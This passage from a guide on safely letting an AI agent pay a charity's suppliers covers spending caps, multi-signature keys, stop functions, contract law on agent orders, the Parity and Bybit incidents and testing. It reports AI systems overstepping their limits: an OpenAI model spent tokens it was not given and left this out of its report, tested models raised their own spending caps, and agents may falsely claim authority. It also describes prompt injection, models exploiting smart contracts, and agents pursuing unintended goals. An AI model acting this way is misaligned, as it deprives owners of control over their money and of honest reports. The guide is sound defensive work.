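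The model also left the spending out of its final report, and OpenAI discovered it only in an audit on 25 September, three months later. The charity should therefore check its invoices against the blockchain's record, not the agent's summary of what it paid.

Before starting the agent, staff can list everything that could authorise a payment or change a rule, and check whether the agent can reach any of it. The list should include recovery phrases, saved banking passwords, old account keys, the administrator's login for the server, and the inbox or phone that receives confirmation codes. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues found in October that 7 of 10 tested models could raise their own spending caps when they could reach the approval channel (*I-HITL*, 2026).

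Breckenridge and colleagues also prove that a service can't reliably distinguish a person's approval from the agent's if the person can reach the service only through a computer the agent controls. The person needs a trusted device outside the agent's control. The device must also prove that it created its own keys, which many common authentication devices can't do. Their prototype uses a phone or a hardware wallet and requires a button press, fingerprint scan or face scan.

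### Who may change a limit

The simplest rule is to let one owner's key change everything. Changes are quick, but whoever steals the key controls the account, and if the owner loses it, nobody can change a limit or withdraw the money.

Requiring several signatures reduces the risks of both theft and loss if the charity chooses the number of keys and required signatures well. Suppose each key has a 2% chance of being stolen and a 2% chance of being lost in a year, all independent. With three keys and two required signatures, a thief needs two keys. The chance that at least two are stolen in a year is 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or about 0.12%.

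| Signatures required | Chance that thieves can act | Chance that lost keys lock staff out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 of 3 | 5.9% | 0.0008% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0008% | 5.9% |

These percentages are only illustrative, and they assume the keys are independent. If the director keeps two of the devices in one drawer, a burglar can take both. Extra signatures also don't protect against a false notice that deceives all the signers. If someone writes that the printer has changed banks, one of the signers should call the printer at the number in the signed contract before anyone approves the new account.

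Delaying changes that weaken the limits gives staff time to notice a bad one. If these changes take effect 48 hours after the signers approve them, a thief who proposes a new supplier has to wait, and the old limits apply in the meantime. Changes that tighten the limits can take effect at once.

The delay protects the charity only if it covers every way of moving the money. In the account described so far, the staff key has full powers, so a thief who stole it could ignore the limits and transfer all 20,000 USDC immediately. The same 48-hour wait must therefore apply to withdrawing funds, replacing the contract's code, adding signers and changing the delay itself. Someone must also watch for proposals and be able to cancel them with a key the thief doesn't have. The drawback is that a new caterer waits two days longer for the first payment.

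The strictest choice is to let nobody change the rules. Then no stolen key or forged notice can raise a limit. But if the caterer switches accounts, the agent can't pay the new one, and if the contract has a bug, nobody can fix it. An expiry date makes this more tolerable. For example, the charity could give the agent an unchangeable permission that lasts a week and write a new one every Monday.

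*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), a working paper from a blockchain foundation, proposes a more general separation in which different parties write an agent's rules, act under them and judge the results. The charity can apply this on a small scale by never letting the agent propose changes to its own policy.

### A contract that somebody can stop

The power to stop payments is much less dangerous than the power to change them. If a thief or a careless employee stops the agent, the landlord gets the rent late. If an attacker takes over the agent, the charity can lose 5,000 over the week if nobody can stop it, but at most 2,000 if someone stops it on the first day.

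Tighter limits leave less for a stop to save in such a case. A stop is more useful when the contract itself has a bug. If the bug lets payments bypass the checks, the whole balance is at risk, and a stop may save it unless the bug has disabled the stop too. The alternative is what happened with The DAO, whose investors got their money back only because Ethereum's community changed the ledger's software.

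An unstoppable contract is most useful to the other party. Suppose the charity puts 300 USDC in escrow for a translation. If the charity can stop the contract at any time, it can take the finished work and then block the payment, so a sensible translator would refuse the job or ask for the money first. A contract that nobody can stop protects the translator from this, but a fault could leave the money stuck.

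A narrower stop can meet both concerns by letting the charity block new jobs while jobs already under way follow their agreed rules. If the parties want a stop that also covers current jobs, they can let someone neutral impose it and make it expire after a few days, so that it can't become a permanent refusal to pay.

The charity's supplier account has no such conflict, because the money belongs to the charity until the agent pays and the suppliers can rely on ordinary contracts. Staff should be able to stop the agent at any time, and the law may require this.

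### Marino and Juels's argument

Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, argue that putting agents and blockchains together is dangerous in a way that giving agents ordinary money is not. Their argument has five premises:

1. **Sovereignty.** No bank or government stands between a blockchain account and its payments, so there is usually nobody who can block them.
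2. **Immutability.** Nobody can reverse a completed payment, and in most cases nobody can delete or alter a smart contract.
3. **Pseudonymity.** Accounts have addresses, not names.
4. **Trustless transactions.** A contract pays automatically when its conditions hold, so strangers can do business without trusting each other.
5. **Faulty or hostile agents.** Agents make mistakes, people misuse them, and an agent may pursue goals its developers didn't intend. Money helps with almost any goal, and agents can act on a very large scale.

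Marino and Juels derive three kinds of harm, which they call autonomy, anonymity and automaticity. Autonomy follows from sovereignty and immutability, because people may be unable to stop a harmful agent or undo what it did. Anonymity follows from pseudonymity, because investigators may be unable to trace the harm to an agent, or even to tell that an agent caused it. Automaticity follows from trustless transactions, because guaranteed payment makes it easier for an agent to recruit helpers, some of whom may not know they are working for a machine.

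In their example, an operator tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit, and the agent publishes a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme. Victims can't get their money back, investigators can't find the agent, and the contract may keep attracting victims after someone shuts the agent down.

Marino and Juels acknowledge exceptions to the premises. Exchanges can identify customers who convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money. Public ledgers help investigators trace payments. Issuers of dollar tokens such as USDC can freeze funds. Immutability is the hardest premise to avoid for an agent that makes ordinary payments. Marino and Juels cite AIxbt, an agent that an attacker manipulated into sending about $100,000 worth of ether.

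They also consider the objection that these are familiar blockchain crimes with a new perpetrator, and reply that agents differ from human criminals in their scale, errors and tendency to adopt intermediate goals. The objection has some force, because a fraudulent contract can already outlast the person who wrote it. But with an agent, there may be no person to arrest or sue.

Marino and Juels propose several remedies for researchers to develop:

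- tests, before release, of what an agent can and will do with a blockchain
- limits on agents' funding and spending
- accounts that need a human signature
- reversible transactions
- stop mechanisms in smart contracts
- monitoring of blockchains for signs of harmful agents
- human approval of unusual payments, with research into how agents might trick people into giving it

The charity's arrangement already uses some of these, and it avoids much of the danger because the account has an owner. Staff can revoke the session key, so the agent isn't autonomous in Marino and Juels's sense. The payments aren't anonymous, because the charity can tell its auditors and suppliers which account is its own. The session key can only send USDC to three known businesses, so the agent can't use it to publish a contract or offer strangers a reward. Payments still can't be reversed, but the limits cap how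 much the charity can lose.

Someone could use the same parts to build an agent that owns itself. Its money would be in a contract that nobody owns or can stop, and its key would exist only inside attested hardware, where not even its creator could read it. Such hardware protects the key from a dishonest host, but it can also keep the key from everyone who might need to intervene. Marino and Juels describe a partnership between ElizaOS, which makes software for agents, and the blockchain project Oasis that already lets developers run agents in protected hardware across a decentralised network.

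The reply that the charity's account has an owner answers only part of the argument, because it doesn't address people who deliberately release agents without limits. Marino and Juels also warn that an agent may learn to use cryptocurrency that nobody gave it, as OpenAI's research model did with test tokens. A limited account can't prevent that, so the agent's workspace must offer no general internet access and no tool for signing with another key.

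### The charity's arrangement

An ordinary server is enough for an agent that handles only invoices, since the contract limits the loss and the invoices aren't very sensitive. If the agent also handles the donor list, attested hardware is worth losing a few per cent in speed, because it keeps the list from the host's staff. Full proofs would make sense if the charity could use an open model and an auditor or funder insisted on knowing which model approved each payment.

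Three employees each keep a key on their own hardware wallet, and the contract divides the powers like this:

| Power | Who has it | When it takes effect | Worst misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay listed suppliers within the limits | The session key | At once | 5,000 USDC a week to the suppliers |
| Stop the agent, or cancel a pending change | Any one employee | At once | Late payments and blocked changes |
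| Restart the agent within the old limits | Any two employees | At once | The same as for the session key |
| Raise a limit, add a supplier, withdraw money, replace a signer or change the code | Any two employees | After 48 hours | The whole balance, if nobody cancels in time |

"At once" here means as soon as the blockchain includes the transaction.

A signer's power to cancel changes should not extend to their own replacement. Otherwise, a thief with one key could cancel every change, including the one that replaces the stolen key.

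The exception helps thieves who get two keys. The remaining employee can cancel their withdrawals but not their proposal to replace the employee's own key, which takes effect after 48 hours. The thieves can then propose another withdrawal, which takes another 48 hours. That gives the charity about four days to persuade Circle to freeze the account's USDC.

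## Giving the limits legal effect

The account's limits control what the agent can pay, but not what it can promise. If the agent emails the caterer an order for a 3,000 USDC dinner, the account has nothing to check because no money moves, but the charity may now owe 3,000 USDC. An agent that can send email could run up debts far above the weekly cap of 5,000 USDC. Whether the charity must pay them depends on contract law, which differs between countries.

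### Preventing an act and answering for it

A gate blocks an action before it happens, whereas the law mostly determines afterwards who has to pay for it. Ciliberto and colleagues note that legal contracts work because a party that breaks one may owe compensation, and that an AI agent is generally not a legal person, so it cannot owe anything. The threat of a lawsuit therefore has to deter the people and companies around the agent.

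The charity needs both technical and legal limits because they fail in different cases. The account doesn't block an inflated invoice from the printer, but a court can compare the invoice with the printer's quote and order a refund. A court can't recover money from a fraudster nobody can find, so the charity has to rely on the supplier list to block that payment.

The gate can also cause the charity to breach its obligations. If a bug makes the account refuse a payment to the landlord, the charity still owes the rent.

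### Who is bound when software makes an agreement

The main US text is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model statute that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Its section 14 covers automated transactions. Under the version in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, the parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed their actions. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person, such as the caterer's manager, who knows that replying will complete the deal.

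The charity therefore can't avoid responsibility for the dinner order by showing that no employee saw it. According to the drafters' comments, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine, and an electronic agent is a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. The drafters also foresaw software that could learn and act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent" to it.

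The Act treats a person's mistakes more leniently than an agent's. If the caterer's manager types 100 meals instead of 10 when dealing with the charity's agent, and the agent gives no chance to correct the error, the manager may be able to cancel. The manager must report the mistake promptly and return anything received without having benefited from it. Only individuals have this right, so if the charity's agent makes the same mistake, the charity has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which is much harder to use. Because a chance to correct the error removes the right to cancel, the agent should also send a summary for the manager to confirm.

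The newer text is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN Commission on International Trade Law adopted in July 2024. It binds nobody until a country enacts it. The text and guide that UNCITRAL (2025) published contain four rules that matter here:

- Article 5 prevents a court from rejecting a contract only because no person reviewed it.
- Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to whoever the parties have agreed on or, if they have agreed nothing, to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An unexpected result doesn't change this.
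- Article 8, which countries may leave out, sometimes stops the other party from relying on an unexpected action.
- Article 10 prevents a party from excusing a breach only because it used an automated system.

To identify the user, a court may consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. For the dinner order, all three factors indicate that the charity is the user, even if the model runs on another company's server. The Model Law leaves open whether the charity has a claim against that company.

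Article 8 could matter after a prompt injection, because the guide applies it to outputs affected by outside interference. Suppose a planted sentence makes the agent order 6,000 sandwiches for an office of twelve. The caterer can't rely on the order if the charity could not reasonably have expected it and the caterer knew, or should have known, that the charity did not expect it. The second condition is much easier to argue for 6,000 sandwiches than for 60. Because prompt injection is a well-known problem, the caterer could dispute the first by arguing that anyone whose agent reads strangers' email should expect strange orders.

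### A limit the supplier can't see

Agency law, which governs people who act for others, has long dealt with secret limits. An employee has actual authority to do what she reasonably believes her employer wants, based on what the employer has told her and done. She has apparent authority if the employer's own words or conduct give an outsider good reason to believe she may act. A charity might honour its purchasing manager's orders for 3,000 for years, then privately tell her to spend no more than 1,000. If she then orders a dinner for 3,000, she has no actual authority to do so, but a caterer who doesn't know about the new limit can usually hold the charity to the order.

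This doctrine was made for people, and American law has usually treated a program as a tool. The Model Law's guide also treats automated systems as tools, though it leaves agency law in place for the people who use them. Under either approach, the charity is probably bound by an ordinary-looking order, because it put the agent in a position to place orders and the caterer had no reason to doubt this one.

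When the agent falsely claims authority, the charity may be more exposed if the agent is treated as a tool than if it is treated as an employee. A human employee can't create apparent authority merely by claiming it, because the impression of authority has to come from the employer. But if the agent is only a tool, its email "I may approve orders up to 10,000" could count as the charity's own statement.

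The charity would have only a weak argument that its limits are public because anyone can read the contract on the blockchain. The Model Law's guide acknowledges that people without special expertise may be unable to read contract terms written in code, and few caterers would think to look. Even a caterer who read the code would learn only that this account pays at most 1,000 at a time. Many organisations use one account for small bills and another for large ones, so a limit on payments is poor evidence of a limit on orders.

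The guide also notes that code often carries out a contract whose terms are written elsewhere. The charity's account is an example. Its daily limit is the charity's instruction to its own software, and it becomes a term of the catering contract only if the parties include it.

The answer changes if the caterer has signed terms stating that agent orders above 1,000 need an employee's signature. The caterer then knows that the agent lacks authority for the 3,000 dinner and normally can't enforce the order. The charity can still lose this protection if staff learn of the order, say nothing and serve the dinner, because a court is likely to find that they accepted the order.

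### Quoine v B2C2

Courts have rarely had to decide how the law of mistake applies when programs make the contract. The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also did most of the routine buying and selling that kept its market active. B2C2, a trading firm, traded there using software that ran with little human involvement.

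Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 director who wrote most of the software, programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when the exchange had too few orders to provide a price. That was about 250 times the market price in April 2017, which was about 0.04 bitcoin.

On 13 April, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program, which lost access to outside prices. The exchange ran short of orders. On 19 April, its software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, when the market value was about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

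Quoine described a completed order as "irreversible" in its terms. In a risk statement elsewhere on its website, it warned that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the court found no term that gave it a right to do so.

Quoine also argued that the trades were invalid because the two customers were mistaken and B2C2 knew it. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knows this. A court may also set a contract aside if the other party should have known of the mistake, but only if that party acted unconscionably.

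The majority rejected this argument for two reasons. First, the customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would not break down, and that mistake did not concern a term of the contracts. Both sides' programs had worked as written and arrived at the price.

Second, even if the mistake had been of the right kind, B2C2 did not have the necessary knowledge. Its software was deterministic (it always gave the same output for the same input), so the majority looked to the knowledge of its programmer, Boonen. They asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the 10-bitcoin offer, and whether he had meant to take advantage of that. Anything he learned between programming the software and the trades would also have counted. He had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, thought it unlikely that anyone would pay it,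 and did not know of the fault until the trades were over.

The majority refused to imagine the two sides meeting to look at the price just before trading, because the parties had chosen a system without a final human check. Jonathan Mance dissented. He thought that any reasonable trader who saw such a price would have recognised a fundamental error, and that the court should be able to reverse the trades. His approach seems fairer, but it makes automated trades less certain, because a judge would have to decide how extreme a price must be to justify reversing a trade.

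It is unclear how the majority's test would apply to a language model. The court stressed that B2C2's program could not develop its own responses to new conditions, but people use language models for that ability. The engineers who trained the model know nothing about the charity's caterer. The employee who wrote the agent's instructions knows more, but may not have considered the price in question. The agent's log might contain the sentence "this price must be a mistake, so order quickly," but it is undecided whether a court would treat that as the charity's knowledge. UNCITRAL considered a rule that would have based findings about state of mind on a system's design and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation, but left the matter to judges.

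The charity shouldn't rely on a court to undo a bad trade. If its agent sold 4 ether for 40 USDC, about 1/250 of the market price, a buyer using a simple program could cite *Quoine* and keep the ether. A post-condition on the sale would cancel it.

### A company that owns the account

Someone must legally own the account. If the charity is a company or another registered body, it can own the account itself. An informal group can set up a "legal wrapper", which is a company or similar body that owns the account, signs agreements and limits the members' liability. One such group is a DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation), whose members pool money in a smart contract and vote on how to use it. Without a wrapper, a court may treat the members as partners, each personally liable for the group's debts.

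The wrapper's charter can refer to the smart contract. Wyoming passed a law in 2021 that lets a DAO register as a limited liability company and requires its filing to identify the smart contract that runs it. A charity could write a similar rule into its constitution, requiring that supplier payments go only through the account at a named address. Code alone can't stop two employees with valid keys from raising a limit for a bad reason, but such a rule can make them answerable for it.

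The charter should name a version of the code as well as an address, because the code at an address can sometimes be replaced. It should also specify whether the text or the code prevails if they conflict. Putting limits in the charter does little to warn suppliers, since many countries protect outsiders who deal with a company in good faith against such limits.

The American law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that a wrapper could exist with nobody inside it. His method uses ordinary American company law:

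1. A person founds a limited liability company and is its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a certain program decides.
3. The person resigns, leaving a company with no members and an agreement that is still in force.

The company could then own property, make contracts and sue as the program directed. The software would in effect have legal personality, even though no legislature had granted it.

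One objection is that the model act many states follow dissolves a company that has had no members for 90 consecutive days. Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can override. Critics answer that an agreement needs parties, and that a court would be unlikely to read a statute about people's businesses as permitting a company with no members. The wording gives Bayern's reading some support, but relying on it to hold real money would be risky, because a court or legislature could reject it at any time.

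A more basic objection is that such a company would have no people for a court to penalize. The court could take the company's money, but it could not disqualify a director or question a member. If the money were also held in a contract that nobody can stop, a judgment might be hard to collect. The charity gains nothing from this arrangement, since its suppliers want a person they can call.

### The EU rule on stopping smart contracts

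Article 36 of the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires a way to stop certain smart contracts. It is narrower than people often assume. As Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal* explains, it covers smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements. It binds vendors of applications that use such contracts, and people whose business involves deploying them for others. They must provide:

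- robust access controls
- a safe way to end or interrupt the contract
- an archive of its transactions and code
- consistency between the code and the data-sharing agreement

The charity's account pays for leaflets, food and rent, so Article 36 doesn't apply. The article could apply to a company that sold a smart contract for releasing payments in return for access to a factory's machine data. The charity's staff still have good practical reasons to keep a stop function, but Article 36 doesn't require one.

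The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a proposed package of changes to EU digital law, would remove these requirements. In *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, Kennedys instead describes the change as replacing the requirements with a link to harmonised technical standards, and expects it to pass.

As of early December 2026, Article 36 is still law. The member states agreed their negotiating position on the package on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. Parliament and the member states must then agree on a text. The part of the Omnibus that changed deadlines in the EU's AI Act has been in force since July, so a headline saying "the Omnibus" has passed may not be about smart contracts.

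### Signed payment mandates

A signed mandate can show a supplier what the agent may do. The best-known scheme is the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google introduced with a group of payment companies in 2025. Marino and Juels list it among the payment systems now open to agents. In its original design, a mandate is a statement of what the user wants, signed with the user's key so that any change to it can be detected.

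If the charity's director is available when the agent has chosen a menu, she could sign a mandate for that exact order and price. If she won't be available, she could sign one beforehand with conditions, such as "lunch for twelve on 14 May from our usual caterer, at most 400 USDC." The payment company receives a further mandate showing that an agent took part and whether she was present.

Suppose the agent then orders a 900 USDC lunch. If the caterer received the mandate, it can't easily claim it believed the agent could spend that much. If the lunch instead cost 380 USDC, the mandate protects the caterer from a director who later denies authorising it. A session key can't serve either purpose, because it restricts the account without giving the caterer any information.

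A mandate proves that someone used the director's key, but the parties can still dispute whether she read the text, whether her phone was free of malicious software, and whether the charity had given her power to approve the purchase. They can also dispute whether a vegetarian menu was what she meant by "lunch", and whether the food arrived. Who bears the loss if the agent was deceived depends on the parties' contract, the payment company's rules and the general law.

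Even a valid signature may not amount to consent. The comments to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act note that people sometimes use a private key only to gain access to a system, without intending to sign anything. Signing a payment request with the session key could be such a use. The signature is an instruction to move money, and the charity shouldn't let anyone treat it as agreement to a supplier's new terms.

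### What the charity should put in writing

The charity can fix most of these problems in a short agreement with each supplier. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers terms, based on the UNCITRAL law, that parties can adopt without waiting for legislation. The text is a working draft from May 2026 that the European Law Institute had not yet approved.

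Under the draft, each party bears the legal effects of what its own automated system does, with an exception for "unexpected outcomes". One definition of that term covers any action outside the parameters written in the contract, and another covers any action outside the parameters a user has set in its own system. The first is better for this purpose because the supplier can check an order against the contract, whereas the second could let the charity escape an order by pointing to a setting only the charity can see.

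The draft also offers several procedures for such outcomes. Under one, the charity is not bound. Under another, the order stands unless the charity objects promptly. Under a third, the charity can object but both parties must agree on the result, so a supplier who wants to keep the sale can refuse. The charity could reasonably ask for the first procedure for orders above a stated limit, because the supplier can recognise these at once, and accept the second for other unexpected outcomes. The charity can object promptly only if someone regularly reads what the agent has sent.

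The draft lets the parties list which automated systems they may use. If the list identifies a model by name, and the charity replaces that model but forgets to update the list, the charity may be in breach. Under one option, it would also have to cover the supplier's losses and could lose the exception for unexpected outcomes. Defining the agent by its job and email address is safer.

The central clause could read:

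```
Orders from agent@charity.example bind the charity only up to
1,000 USDC per order and 2,000 USDC per day. A larger order binds
the charity only if an employee named in Annex 1 has signed it.
No statement by the agent can change these limits.
```

The last sentence deals with an agent that lies about its authority. The other clauses cover events that the account can't detect or repair:

| Clause | What it adds to the code |
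|---|---|
| The limits on orders, as above | The account limits payments but can't stop the agent from making promises |
| A new bank or blockchain account takes effect only after an employee has confirmed it by calling the number in the contract. Until then, paying the old account settles the debt | The supplier list blocks a fraudster's account, and the clause protects the charity if a genuine change comes late |
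| The supplier returns duplicate payments and overpayments within 14 days | The blockchain can't reverse a payment |
| If the account refuses a payment that is due, staff pay it another way within seven days | The account can refuse a valid invoice, and the supplier needs another way to get paid |
| The written terms prevail over the code, and a payment doesn't accept new terms | A bug can't become part of the bargain |
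| The blockchain's record is evidence that a payment took place, but not that the goods arrived | The account has no information about deliveries |

The charity also needs two documents that suppliers never sign. An internal resolution should name the employees who hold keys, state when they may raise a limit, and require them to record why. A contract with the model or wallet provider should require the provider to keep logs and hand them over in a dispute, and should state what the provider owes if its fault causes a loss. Many standard terms exclude most of this liability, so staff should read them before relying on a claim against the provider.

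The limits in the supplier agreements and in the account have to match. If staff raise the account's limit to 1,500 USDC per payment but leave the agreements at 1,000 per order, the agent can pay for orders that don't bind the charity. The 48-hour delay before an increase takes effect gives staff time to send suppliers the new figure. A reduction takes effect in the account at once, but if staff lower the limit to 500 without telling suppliers, the agent can still commit the charity to 1,000, because a supplier who hasn't heard of the change can rely on the old limit.

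## Testing whether the enforcement holds

The weekly cap of 5,000 USDC depends on code, keys and people, and any of them can fail. Staff can test most of the arrangement in a day or two, using a copy of the account that holds test tokens:

1. List the trusted components, which are the parts that must work correctly for the cap to hold. Name a person or company who answers for each.
2. Assume a hostile agent. Replace the model with a tester who has the session key and all the agent's tools. If the model stayed in place and declined to steal, staff would learn nothing about the gate.
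3. Try every forbidden action, along with the nearest permitted one. A payment of 1,000 USDC should succeed and one of 1,000.000001 should fail. Without the permitted payments, an account that refused everything would pass the test.
4. Rehearse revocation. Choose an hour when one key-holder is away, have another stop the agent, and measure how long it takes until a payment of 1 USDC fails.
5. Repeat the tests after every change to the code, the keys or the agent's tools.

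The tester should judge the results by who ends up with the money, as Ghosh did, because a gate with a bad policy will log a theft as a permitted payment.

| Trusted component | Who answers for it | What to try | How a failure would appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| The account's code | Its developer | Pay a stranger, exceed each limit, call `approve`, send a batch | The test balance falls, or a stranger gains an approval |
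| The agent's computer | The employee who runs it | Search it, as the agent, for passwords, recovery phrases and confirmation codes | The search finds something that can move money or change a rule |
| The three staff keys | The employees who hold them | Add a supplier with one key, then with two, and pay it before 48 hours pass | The change takes effect early, or nobody notices the proposal |
| The supplier list | The employee who maintains it | Send a false notice that the printer has changed banks | The new account gets onto the list without a phone call |
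| The stop function | The employee on duty | Stop the agent on a Saturday night | The next payment succeeds, or nobody can find a key |
| The wrapper around the donor list | The developer who installed it | Add an invented donor with a real mailbox, then ask the agent to reveal the list | The invented name turns up in a message, or the mailbox receives letters |
| USDC and the blockchain | Circle and Ethereum's developers | Nothing the charity can test | A public warning, or transfers that stop working |

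Staff should also write down what passing these tests doesn't establish. A table in Ghosh's paper lists what the method guarantees, which losses it only limits, and which dangers it doesn't cover. In the charity's version, inflated invoices would go under limited losses, and orders sent by email and leaks through timing would go under dangers not covered. Someone other than the designer should check the table, since only an outside audit found the flaw in Ghosh's first draft.

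### What review, tests and proofs establish

A code reviewer can notice that a rule is missing. If the developer never thought about approvals, no test of the written rules will reveal the gap, but an experienced reviewer may ask about it. But reviewers get tired and overlook things, and a clean review shows only that a particular reviewer found nothing.

Automated tests run the code and compare the result with the expected one, which establishes what happens only for the inputs they try. Many testers add fuzzing, in which a program generates large numbers of random inputs, but even this usually tries only a small fraction of the possible inputs. A payment of up to 1,000 USDC can take a billion different values, because one USDC has a million units. If a bug affects just one of those values, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding it. Testers therefore also test the values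 next to each limit.

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every input at once. Take the claim that the agent's total spending never exceeds the cap. In the account's code, `p.paidInTotal` records the total for one session key. Call it T, and call the amount of a new payment a. The proof goes step by step through the account's history:

```
Claim:  T <= 5,000 after every request.

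Start:  T = 0, so the claim is true.
Step:   Suppose T <= 5,000 before a request.
        If a check fails, the blockchain undoes every change,
        so T stays the same.
        If all checks pass, then T + a <= 5,000,
        and the new total is T + a.
```

The claim is true at the start and no request can make it false, so it is always true. The proof also requires that no other function changes T and that the addition does not overflow, both of which a verification tool would check. Computers store numbers in a fixed space, and in some languages a sum too large for that space wraps around to a small number, which would pass the test. The charity's code avoids this because it refuses any amount above 1,000 before doing the addition.

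However, the same claim about the whole account is false, because the code keeps a separate total for each key. A verification tool would report a counterexample in which a payment of 5,000 with key A is followed by another 5,000 with its replacement, key B, for a total of 10,000. If the code keeps a single total for the account, the claim can be proved.

A proof that total spending never exceeds the cap can fail even when every payment follows the rules. If the agent has spent 4,000 and staff then lower the cap to 3,000, the total exceeds the cap. The developer should instead prove that no payment takes the total above the cap in force at that moment.

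A proof also doesn't show that the values staff enter are correct. It holds even if someone has set the cap at 5 billion by mistake, so staff still need to make a test payment on the real account.

### Parity

In November 2017, a flaw in Parity Technologies' wallet software froze about 514,000 ether, then worth roughly $150 million. The software let several people control an account together. To save on fees, each wallet contained very little code and relied on a shared contract, called a library, for the rest.

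The library included a function that set a wallet's owners. Each new wallet ran this function once, but nobody had run it on the library itself. On 6 November, a user did so, became the library's owner, and then called another function that deleted the library. The wallets that relied on it still held their ether but no longer had any code that could send it. According to Parity's report, this affected 587 wallets.

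Months earlier, a contributor had suggested that Parity run the set-up function on the library, which would have repaired the flaw. Parity didn't recognise the danger, so it treated the change as a convenience and left it for a later update.

Even the frozen wallets would satisfy the property that spending never exceeds a cap, because they can't spend anything. The charity needs a second property, that any two employees can always withdraw the money within 48 hours unless someone cancels. The tester should also use an address with no authority over the account to call every function of every contract the account relies on, which would have exposed Parity's flaw in minutes.

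### Bybit

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion, mostly in ether, from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Bybit kept the money in an account made by Safe that required several signatures to transfer funds, and the account's code worked as designed.

The thieves had broken into the computer of a Safe developer and changed the website that Bybit's staff used to prepare transactions. The altered page worked normally for other customers. It showed Bybit's signers what looked like a routine transfer but sent their signing devices an instruction that replaced the account's code with the thieves' own. The signers approved the instruction, and the thieves emptied the account. Investigators hired by Bybit traced the attack to Safe's systems and found no sign that anyone had broken into Bybit's.

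Since every signer was looking at the same false page, more signatures would not have helped much, but a second way to read the instruction would have. The charity's signers can decode each transaction on a separate computer, with software from a different supplier, and compare the result with what their hardware wallets display. If a device shows only a string of digits that nobody can interpret, the signer should refuse to sign.

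A 48-hour delay on code changes would also have given Bybit a chance to stop the theft, if someone had read the pending change from the blockchain itself. Staff can rehearse this check once or twice a year by having a colleague prepare a test transaction that differs from its description and seeing whether any signer notices.

### How well models find flaws in contracts

AI models can now do some of this testing, and some of the attacking. Anthropic's SCONE-bench, from December 2025, contains 405 contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. Ten models together produced working attacks on 207 of them, taking about $550 million in simulated funds. Some of those attacks may have been in the models' training data, but the three best models also succeeded on 19 of the 34 contracts exploited after March 2025, taking $4.6 million in simulated funds.

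Anthropic's researchers also ran two models on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. Each found two new flaws, together worth $3,694. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, so an attacker would barely have made a profit.

OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm followed in February 2026 with EVMbench, built from about 120 serious flaws that professional auditors had found. GPT-5.3-Codex carried out just over 70% of the attacks, compared with about a third for GPT-5, which was six months older. Models did worse at finding flaws without a target, and the best one detected fewer than half. OpenAI noted that the models sometimes stopped after finding one problem, which is enough for an attacker but not for a defender, who has to find every flaw.

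OpenAI and Anthropic have both released much stronger models since, so these scores probably understate the current danger.

The charity's account code is public, like most code on a blockchain, so keeping it out of the agent's workspace achieves little. An outsider can have another model study the code, then plant the exact steps of an attack in an invoice. The agent also has a session key, so it can reach flaws that a stranger can't.

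At SCONE-bench's price of $1.22 per scan, a thief can profit from scanning even if very few contracts have flaws. If a successful attack on an account like the charity's yields 20,000 USDC, the thief breaks even when about one account in 16,000 is vulnerable.

The usual reply is that defenders can use the same models first, which is a good answer for a new contract. Before the contract holds any money, the developer can give the strongest available model the source code, a session key and a test copy of the account, and ask it to take more than 5,000. This test costs very little, and the developer can fix any flaws the model finds.

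The reply is weaker for a contract that already holds money. A model released next year may find a flaw that this year's models missed, so staff would have to repeat the exercise with each major release. When nobody can change the contract, finding the flaw first helps only if staff can move the money out before a thief acts. More people check widely used code, but one flaw in it exposes every account that uses it, as happened with Parity's library.

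### The cryptography underneath

All of this assumes that nobody can forge a signature. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The joint statement says the weaknesses are mathematical, have always existed, and pose no immediate threat to the public. It also says they do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards agency NIST, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards by the first half of 2027.

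The statement names no algorithm and doesn't estimate what an attack would cost, so it is unclear whether blockchain signatures are affected. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that three US agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, while a notice from one of them, the National Security Agency, described a "significant threat" on the same day. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected.

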